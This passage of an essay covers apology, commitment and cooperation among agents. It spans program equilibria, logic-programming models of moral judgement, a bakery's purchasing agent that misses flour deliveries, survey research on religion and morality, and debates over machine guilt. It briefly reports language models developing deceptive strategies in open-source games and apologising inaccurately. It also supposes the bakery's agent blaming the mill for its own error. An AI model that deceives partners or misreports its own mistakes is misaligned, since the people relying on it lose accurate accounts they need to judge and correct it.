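*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this with programs that look for a mathematical proof about each other's behaviour. One later version, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they search through long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which holds that if a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Here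 the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, a proof therefore exists. DupocBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and no program can exploit it.

A program could instead simulate the other program to see what it does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider this relatively robust, because it responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike. But if each program starts by simulating the other, neither ever finishes. One remedy is for each program to cooperate with a small probability without simulating the other, and otherwise to simulate it and copy what it does. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates without starting another, and each program above it copies that cooperation,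 so both players cooperate.

Language models don't fit this theory well, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers and nobody can yet prove from these what a model will do. But they can write short programs to play for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* and saw both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerge. The other player also needs a guarantee that the program it read is the one that will run.

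Partial information about the opponent may be enough. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive only a probability for each program the opponent might be using. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased the amount of cooperation that was stable and the amount that evolved.

### Judging a single act

These programs predict what another agent will do but don't judge whether the action is right. Pereira and Saptawijaya model moral judgement with logic programs, which derive conclusions from explicit facts and rules. The programmer specifies the possible actions, a goal, and constraints that exclude impermissible actions. The system finds the actions that reach the goal without violating a constraint, then ranks them by their consequences.

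Their constraints come from the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a harmful side effect but forbids using the harm as a means to a good end. To distinguish the two, the system tests whether the good result would still have happened without the harm. It first infers the background facts that explain its observations, then changes the program so that the harm doesn't occur and checks whether the good result still follows.

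In one test case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Somebody can divert it onto a side track that loops back towards them, but a heavy man on that track would stop it and be killed. Because his death would be a means of saving the five, the doctrine of double effect forbids diverting the trolley. The doctrine of triple effect permits it, because it distinguishes acting *in order to* hit the man from acting *because* the trolley will hit him. Both doctrines forbid pushing the man onto the track. The system can apply either doctrine, but the programmer has to choose one and decide which effects count as harms.

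Pereira and Saptawijaya hope to connect such reasoning with the evolution of norms in populations. They expect that agents in a network could use it to adjust their strategies, which may lead to more cooperation, but this is more a plan than a result. In the population models, agents copy strategies that earn more, whatever the reasons behind them. Suppose one agent delivers on time because it judges a breach impermissible, and another does so to avoid a fine. Agents that copy either one will deliver on time, but if the fines stop, only those that also copied the first agent's reasons will continue. A model that linked individual reasoning to the evolution of norms would need to specify how reasons spread and when a judgement outweighs a loss of payoff.

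### A broken delivery agreement

Suppose a bakery's purchasing agent agrees with a mill's sales agent to take flour every Monday morning for ten weeks. The bakery places €1,000 with a payment service as a deposit. The purchasing agent then enters the deliveries in its calendar for Tuesdays. On the first Monday, the mill's lorry driver finds the loading bay locked and drives back, which costs the mill €400.

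The first possible failure is in the declaration. If the contract specifies only "early each week", the bakery may not have broken it. The contract may also not cover missed deliveries. In the catering experiment, agents generally left out clauses for such events unless prompted to include them.

The mill notices the missed delivery at once but doesn't know the cause, and it may suspect that the bakery has found cheaper flour. The bakery's agent checks its calendar, sees "Tuesday" and concludes that the lorry came a day early, so each side now thinks the other broke the agreement. To discover its mistake, the agent has to compare the calendar with the signed contract, which is impossible if the owner has reset the agent since the signing and kept only the calendar.

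An admission should then identify the broken term, the cause and the harm, so that both sides agree on what happened. The agent may instead blame the mill, or apologise for something that wasn't its fault, as some language models did in the prisoner's dilemma. The bakery might also forbid its agent from admitting anything that could create legal liability.

Compensation of €400 covers the mill's loss, but the agent may need approval to spend that much, or the mill may claim €900. Paying also isn't always evidence of an honest mistake. If buying elsewhere that week would have saved the bakery €250, a deliberate breach would have left it €150 worse off after compensation, but a saving of €600 would have left it €200 better off.

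To change its behaviour, the agent could copy dates directly from the signed contract. A note in its memory to be more careful might not prevent the same error, and a reset could delete the note. If the bakery has several copies of the agent, every copy needs the same change, and a later model update could undo it.

Finally, the mill has to decide how far to trust the bakery again. A few successful deliveries are poor evidence that the repair worked. Even an unrepaired agent, if it made this mistake in one week out of ten, would have a 59% chance of going five weeks without repeating it (0.9⁵). That chance would fall below 10% only after 22 weeks, and the agreement lasts ten. The mill could instead ask to test the repaired software on a thousand invented contracts, which nobody could ask of a human purchasing manager. The test could still mislead if the invented contracts were too simple,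 or if the bakery later ran a different version.

### When one side is a person

If software agents represent both companies, the agents need a shared definition of a breach, lasting identities, a payment service that both accept, and limits on what each may spend or admit. The apology can be a short record of the breached clause, the error and the repair, because neither agent needs comforting.

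Now suppose the mill's owner handles her own orders. She can't read a contract written as code, so somebody has to translate it, and the translation may contain errors. Translation is feasible for simple contracts. Sajja and colleagues checked a language model's translations of 159 catering agreements into formal terms and found no mistakes. The owner also needs to know that she is dealing with a machine and to be able to reach an employee who can overrule it.

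Harland and colleagues write that an apology serves to give the victim emotional support, restore the offender's social and moral standing, and convey information. A record of the error and its repair mainly conveys information. The mill's owner may also want to know that somebody at the bakery cares about the trouble it caused her. Harland and colleagues distinguish between trust in someone's ability, in their integrity and in their benevolence, and a successful software test is evidence only of ability.

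The person most affected by the mistake may not be a party to the agreement. The lorry driver waited outside a locked loading bay and had to make the trip again, but the €400 goes to the mill. The two agents could settle the dispute without recording that he was there.

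## Whether the components can stand without religious or philosophical grounding

The bakery seems to owe the lorry driver an apology, whatever its contract with the mill says. A theologian might explain this by a divine command to love one's neighbour, and a Kantian by a duty to respect every person. Pereira's programme claims to need neither explanation, but that could mean three different things:

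- People with no religion can still apologise, forgive and keep promises.
- A scientist can describe these practices, and what they do for a group, without adopting a doctrine about right and wrong.
- The practices can have authority without a doctrine, so that the bakery really ought to apologise even if no god or principle of reason requires it.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. Atheists might apologise every day even if nobody could define an apology in neutral terms, and a neutral definition wouldn't show that anyone ought to apologise.

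### Morality among people without a religion

In a 2019 poll cited in *The amoral atheist?* (Ståhl, 2021), 44% of Americans said that belief in God is necessary for morality. To test this view, Ståhl compared the moral values of believers and unbelievers in four surveys, two with a total of 429 Americans and two with a total of 4,193 people in the United States and Sweden. Unbelief is common in Sweden, so atheists there haven't had to reject what most of their neighbours think.

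Believers and unbelievers barely differed on care and fairness. In the two large surveys, belief in God accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how strongly people endorsed these values, but 11% to 13% of the variation for loyalty, authority and purity. Moral foundations theorists call these three values "binding" because they are supposed to hold groups together. Political views explained only a small part of that difference. Unbelievers were somewhat more willing to judge acts such as killing or treason by their consequences. In the two smaller surveys, they were no more amoral than believers.

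Ståhl doubts that disbelief itself weakens the binding values. People who grew up among neighbours who made visible sacrifices for their religion were more likely to believe in God and also endorsed the binding values more strongly. The same was true of people who saw the world as dangerous. Belief accounted for 12.5% of the variation in binding values, but only 2.9% once Ståhl controlled for both factors. Each survey took place at a single time, so the results can't establish causation.

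The surveys also recorded what people said they valued, mostly in two rich countries with a Christian history, and the questionnaire had no items on apology, guilt or promises. They therefore show that unbelievers share the concerns that an apology usually addresses, but don't show whether unbelievers apologise as often as believers. In a study of everyday life that Ståhl cites, believers and unbelievers reported moral and immoral acts, by their own definitions, at the same rate.

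Studies of generosity find small differences between religious and non-religious people. Kelly, in *A meta-analysis of religious prosociality*, combined 179 results from 167,508 people and found a correlation of 0.10 between being religious and behaving helpfully, which explains about 1% of the variation. When people described their own behaviour, the correlation was 0.15. *Divine Prosociality*, which combines 39 experiments in which people divided money between themselves and someone else, finds believers slightly more generous.

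Atheists may still find it harder than believers to convince others that they are sincere. In *Everything Is Permitted?* (2014), Americans, including atheists, who read about somebody committing an immoral act readily assumed that the person was an atheist. *Intuitive moral bias favors the religiously faithful* (2024) replicates the finding and suggests that it may arise because people associate faith with helpfulness. If so, a victim might discount an atheist's apology even when it is as sincere as a believer's. Neither study tested apologies, but a trial could easily do so by varying only the offender's religion.

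### Whom a watching god protects

Religion might matter more for the range of people to whom someone feels obliged. *Religion and Morality* describes a theory by Ara Norenzayan and colleagues about how belief in gods helped societies grow. Cheats can hide more easily among strangers in a large society than among neighbours in a village, but people who believe that a god sees and punishes all cheating still have a reason not to cheat.

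In *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (2019), Lang, Purzycki and colleagues tested the theory with 2,228 people, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Hindus in Mauritius and Buddhists in Tyva. In one game, each participant sat alone with 30 coins, a two-coloured die and two cups. One cup belonged to the participant (or, in another round, to a local member of the same religion), and the other to a stranger of that religion in a distant village. Before each roll, the participant silently picked a cup. The participant was supposed to put the coin in that cup if the die showed one colour, and in the other cup if it showed the other colour. Nobody could detect cheating on a single roll, but honest players would put 15 coins in each cup on average. In a second game, participants divided 10 coins however they liked.

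Participants also answered four questions about whether their god watches and punishes people. Compared with those who scored lowest, those who scored highest had 26% higher odds of putting a coin in the distant stranger's cup instead of their own. That would raise 15 coins out of 30 to nearly 17. In the second game, the stranger received up to 1.25 more coins out of 10. Believing that the god rewards people made no clear difference.

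Lang and colleagues also reminded some participants of their god, for example with religious images on a tablecloth. These participants treated distant co-religionists no better than participants in a neutral setting did. Lang and colleagues suggest that people in the neutral setting were already sharing almost equally, which left little room for improvement. The evidence for cause and effect is therefore mostly correlational.

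Whether people believe their god cares about morality seems to matter less than whether they believe it watches and punishes. *Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner et al., 2023) used data from the same project, in which participants had listed what angers their god. The share of each list that concerned benefits or harm to other people did not reliably predict how fairly the participant treated distant co-religionists. A god who watches and punishes resembles the third party in the commitment models who collects the penalty for a broken agreement, but there is no hiring cost. Religion may therefore give believers enforcement more than a reason why cheating is wrong, and a court or a deposit can also provide enforcement.

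The results for people of other religions were less consistent. Belief in a punishing god made no reliable difference when participants in the die game chose between themselves and an outsider. When the choice was between an outsider and a distant co-religionist, the belief tended to go with favouring outsiders at Christian sites and co-religionists elsewhere. Lang and colleagues advise caution about this contrast, which they found in an exploratory analysis.

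*Thinking About God Encourages Prosociality Toward Religious Outgroups* reports more encouraging results from later experiments, in which 4,753 Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Jews could share money with strangers from other religious groups. Participants gave 11% more when first asked to think about God, according to Religion News Service.

Pasek, Vishkin and colleagues (2025), in *In Their God We Trust*, extended this to trust, with 1,784 people in the United States, Israel and Fiji. One player could send money to a second, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. In some rounds the second player first had to think about what God would want, and the first player knew this. In all three countries, thinking about God increased cooperation within and between religious groups. Muslims and Jews in Israel, for example, trusted each other more when the other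 player was thinking about God, even though the two groups understand God differently. But each participant played with and without the instruction, so some may have guessed what the experimenters expected.

Everyday giving can look more partisan. Goldner, Zamir and colleagues found in *Religious People Donate More and Are More Courteous than Secular Individuals* that religious people in Jerusalem gave more than secular people, especially to religious fundraisers. *Helping Across Boundaries* cites a field experiment in China in which Muslims favoured their own group while Christians and Buddhists showed no clear preference. Religion can evidently leave a practice such as keeping promises in place while widening or narrowing the group of people it covers. Whether the group widens or narrows seems to depend on the religion, the place and what people have just been thinking about.

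### Describing a practice without approving of it

A scientist can choose to study what makes people cooperate, rather than what makes them obedient or independent, without taking a moral stand, though a critic might disagree. For example, a criminologist can study how price-fixing cartels survive while hoping that they fail.

Cartels even fit the models of apology. Suppose two cement firms secretly agree to keep prices high, and one undercuts the other because of a clerical error. It admits the mistake and pays for the lost sales, and the cartel continues. A modeller could correctly report that a costly apology restored cooperation, but the payoff table leaves out the customers, who pay too much for cement. In the original prisoner's dilemma, too, the suspects cooperate by keeping quiet, which their victims would probably not want.

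The criticism is fairer when a modeller treats more cooperation as a better result. In *Software sans Emotions but with Ethical Discernment*, Pereira says that restricting free-riders' access to a public good leads to "more favourable societal outcomes", which he measures by contributions. He puts "immoral" in quotation marks when describing free-riders, but not "bad guys" when describing exploiters. These phrases are comments on the science rather than part of it, since deleting them would not change any result.

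The words "wrong" and "sincere" are harder to delete. A modeller can define a wrong as a breach of a rule that both parties accept, and a sincere apology as one made by someone who intends to keep the rule in future. Both definitions work for the cartel, but they fail where one party never accepted the rule. Suppose an enslaved man runs away, is caught, and apologises to his owner under threat of a whipping. A researcher who records a wrong, an apology and a return to cooperation has taken the owner's side. To avoid this, the researcher would have to write that the owner regarded the escape as a wrong and the man probably didn't.

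This kind of reporting also works for Nick Smith's requirement that an offender recognise the act as wrong. A historian who does not believe in sin can write that a monk confessed a sin, because the moral concept belongs to the monk. Similarly, a psychologist can report that an offender believes he did wrong without agreeing that he did.

Researchers do need to understand what it means to consider an act wrong, even though they don't need a doctrine about which acts are wrong. An anthropologist without that understanding could see a man give his neighbour a chicken but couldn't tell whether he was apologising, paying a debt or buying something. The anthropologist also has to judge whether the local idea of a wrong is close enough to the one in the theory, as with the Malagasy relatives who help to repair the damage from somebody else's incest.

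### Whether morality is one kind of thing

Listing the components of morality also assumes that morality is a single thing with parts. It may instead be like jade, which jewellers treat as one stone but which is actually two minerals with different chemical formulas.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the psychologist Thalia Wheatley think that moral judgement is similarly disunified. In *The Disunity of Morality and Why It Matters to Philosophy* (2012), they look for a feature that all moral judgements share and that distinguishes them from other judgements. They consider subject matter, function and brain processes, among other candidates, and conclude that none qualifies. Condemning a murder, a broken promise and a desecrated grave may involve quite different processes. If so, a claim about the purpose of morality in general is as doubtful as a claim about the chemistry of jade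 in general.

In *Morality: A Historical Invention* (2018), the philosopher Edouard Machery accepts that people everywhere have norms, but argues that only some cultures came to treat moral norms as a separate kind. On his view, a researcher who asks which of a society's rules are moral may be sorting them by a distinction that the society doesn't make.

A small study of Amish schoolchildren, which O'Connor mentions, is some evidence that people other than philosophers draw the distinction. The children agreed that working on Sunday would be all right if God said so, but most did not agree that stealing would be. Even children in a devout community may separate rules that depend on God's word from rules that don't. Machery could reply that Amish children have inherited the distinction from European Christianity, and a study of one community can't refute him.

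O'Connor studies traits that contribute to moral behaviour one at a time. She is not much interested in where morality begins, and cites the philosopher Stephen Stich's argument that this question has no good answer. Her list of traits is incomplete but much longer than Pereira's, and includes gratitude, disgust, gossip and bias towards one's own group. Traits can also be hard to count, since one classification of emotions she cites has eight and another has 27, and researchers disagree about how guilt differs from shame.

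Pereira and colleagues could accept most of this. Apology could be a good object of study even if morality is not, just as each of the two minerals sold as jade can be studied on its own. They would only have to narrow their claim about "most moral systems", which the evidence on purity rules already gives them reason to do.

### The honest burglar

Suppose four burglars agree to divide everything equally and to pay double for anything they hide. One of them pockets a necklace, regrets it, tells the others and hands over twice its value. They forgive him, and the gang stays together for years. Commitment, guilt, apology and forgiveness have all worked as the models predict. It doesn't follow that he ought to have confessed, much less that he ought to help with the next burglary.

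David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining how. Getting from "apology keeps the gang together" to "a gang member ought to apologise" requires a further premise, such as "people ought to do whatever keeps their group together". But that premise would also oblige the member to commit burglaries if burglaries helped keep the gang together.

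Curry sensibly ranks wider cooperation above narrower, and so condemns these burglars as well as loyal bank robbers. Because Curry requires both sides to gain, a majority robbing a minority doesn't count as cooperation. The theory gives less guidance about how to treat people with nothing to offer. If a powerful country could gain nothing by dealing with a few hundred islanders, there would be no shared benefit to protect, yet most people would think it wrong to drive them off their land.

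To explain why anybody should follow the ranking, Curry's *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?* (2006) adopts Hume's view that values are projections of natural human desires, and moral values are projections of desires for the common good. On this view, an "ought" depends on what people want. This gives most burglars a reason to stop, since they presumably want honest doctors and safe homes for their children. But a burglar who cares about nobody outside the gang could understand all this and carry on without any error of fact or logic.

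In *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017), Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser argue that one important strand of moral thinking is about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it, so moral claims can be true or false in the same way as other claims about social life. "Stealing from neighbours is wrong" would then be partly a claim about what theft does to a community, and people who get such claims right do better with others. Sterelny and Fraser call this at most a partial vindication. Many people think that theft is wrong whether or not the thief cares about the community, and facts about cooperation don't establish that.

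Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), treats ethics as a technology that people invented to deal with failures of altruism, which had made life in small groups tense and unstable. A moral code improves when it deals with these failures better. The burglars' code prevents them among four people but produces them toward every household the four rob, so Kitcher's account counts it as a poor code. The account thus explains, without appeal to a god, how one code can be better than another. However, inventing something for a purpose doesn't oblige anyone to keep using it for that purpose.

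All three replies offer conditional authority. Someone who wants to live with others on terms they could accept has good reason to keep promises and make amends. This is a substantial result because nearly everybody wants this to some extent, but it gives no such reason to the burglar who doesn't want it at all.

A religious doctrine doesn't automatically persuade him either. "God forbids theft" is also a statement about what is, so he can ask why he ought to obey. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. On the first answer, theft would be wrong even without God's command, while on the second, a different command could have made it right. The Amish children who thought that stealing would stay wrong had in effect chosen the first answer. Many theologians reply that God's commands express a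 good nature and couldn't have been otherwise, but this leaves the question of why that nature counts as good.

A Kantian tries to show that the burglar contradicts himself, because he steals property while relying on other people to respect it. If the argument worked, it would bind him regardless of what he wanted, and the components would gain an authority that no simulation could give them. Philosophers have disputed for more than two centuries whether it works.

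### Evolved origins and moral truth

Some philosophers think evolutionary explanations undermine moral authority. Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns that his belief came from such a pill should stop trusting it until he finds evidence, because the pill would have produced the belief whoever had won. Joyce argues that moral beliefs are in a similar position. Natural selection favoured people who believed cheating was wrong because the belief made them better partners, and it would have done so even if nothing were really wrong.

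Beliefs about lions have evolved origins too, but fearing lions helped our ancestors only because there were lions. An evolutionary explanation of the belief that cheating is wrong needs to mention only the advantages of cooperating.

The same reasoning can explain why morality feels objective. O'Connor describes a tendency to experience moral rules as binding on everyone, whatever their culture. She summarises the philosopher Kyle Stanford's account, in which this tendency helped people coordinate because those who judged an act to be right also felt obliged to do it themselves. A person with this tendency would feel that theft is objectively wrong even if there were no objective wrongs.

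Sterelny and Fraser have a good reply. If moral facts are partly facts about cooperation, then selection for good cooperators would also have favoured people who got some of those facts right, just as it favoured people who noticed lions. This convinces only people who already accept their account of moral facts. Sharon Street's version of the argument, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), allows this kind of answer, because she argues against the view that values exist independently of what anybody values.

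The debunker also needs to show that selection shaped the beliefs in question. According to O'Connor, moral psychology results from biological evolution, cultural evolution and individual learning, and researchers have to work out case by case how much each contributes. The simulations can't help with this, since they don't distinguish inheritance from imitation. A debunker may answer that beliefs also spread through culture because they are useful. But people sometimes change a moral belief after an argument, as some did about slavery, and the usefulness of the old belief doesn't explain that.

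Debunking arguments also threaten religious grounding. If belief in punishing gods spread because it made strangers easier to trust, as Norenzayan and colleagues propose, then it could have spread whether or not such gods exist. That doesn't show the belief is false, but a believer who dismisses secular morality because of its evolutionary origin faces the same objection to belief in punishing gods.

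### Whether playing the role is enough

This leaves open whether a machine could have the components. Functionalists hold that guilt is whatever plays guilt's role, and their best argument begins with how people treat each other. A victim never observes an offender's remorse directly, only that he admits the wrong, repairs the damage and does not repeat it when he next has the chance. Suppose a machine did the same in every situation, including ones nobody had prepared it for. If she accepted his apology but rejected the machine's, she would have to explain why it matters what the offender is made of.

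Pereira adds that a mental state does not have to exist at any fixed physical level. What counts as hardware depends on what an analyst treats as given, and a program can run on an "abstract machine" that is itself software. He would therefore reject the demand to find guilt in the silicon, just as nobody would look for a spreadsheet in a single transistor.

This argument shows less than it seems to, because functionalists disagree about how finely to describe a role. If guilt's role is to make offences lead to a loss and then to better behaviour, the reformers in the simulations have guilt. In people, guilt also keeps the victim in mind, makes excuses harder to believe and spoils the offender's enjoyment of any gain, none of which a counter with a threshold does. A functionalist can therefore hold that a machine could feel guilty but that no simulated agent has yet.

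Critics who think that guilt requires feeling can point to research, cited by O'Connor, in which psychopaths reason and learn well but, because of emotional deficits, don't behave morally in the normal way. So in humans, intelligence doesn't replace the missing emotion. Pereira would answer that there can be "distinct roads to the same behaviour", and that a machine might reach moral behaviour in a way that people can't. That is possible, but critics can also argue that such a machine doesn't give victims what they are owed. Victims want offenders to feel guilt partly because it hurts, and a program that deducts points from its own score doesn't mind the loss.

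Other critics emphasise understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands nothing. Likewise, a program could produce a perfect apology without grasping that it had hurt anyone. Some of the language models in the prisoner's dilemma experiments apologised after their partner had exploited them, which seems to be an example. A functionalist can reply that those apologies failed by functional standards too, since they didn't match what had happened. Searle's argument is harder to answer when the performance never fails, and philosophers still disagree about whether the man, the rule book and the room together would then understand Chinese.

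Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that we can hold an agent responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish it only if it can suffer. An apology invites others to hold the speaker to account, so an agent that nobody can hold to account would be offering accountability it can't provide.

A defender of machines as moral agents can point out that courts fine companies and customers demand apologies from them, even though a company has no feelings of its own. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), distinguish being the source of a moral wrong from being responsible for it. On their view, people can correct, disconnect or delete an artificial agent for what it did without blaming it. The critic will reply that a company consists of people who can feel ashamed or lose their jobs, and that deleting a program protects others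 without making the program answer for anything.

The mill's software can work without settling this dispute, but the lorry driver may care about it. The purchasing agent could compensate him with €50 and accurately explain the calendar mistake, but he could still reasonably ask who is sorry. If an employee rang him to apologise, that would answer his question, but the apology would come from the employee rather than the machine.
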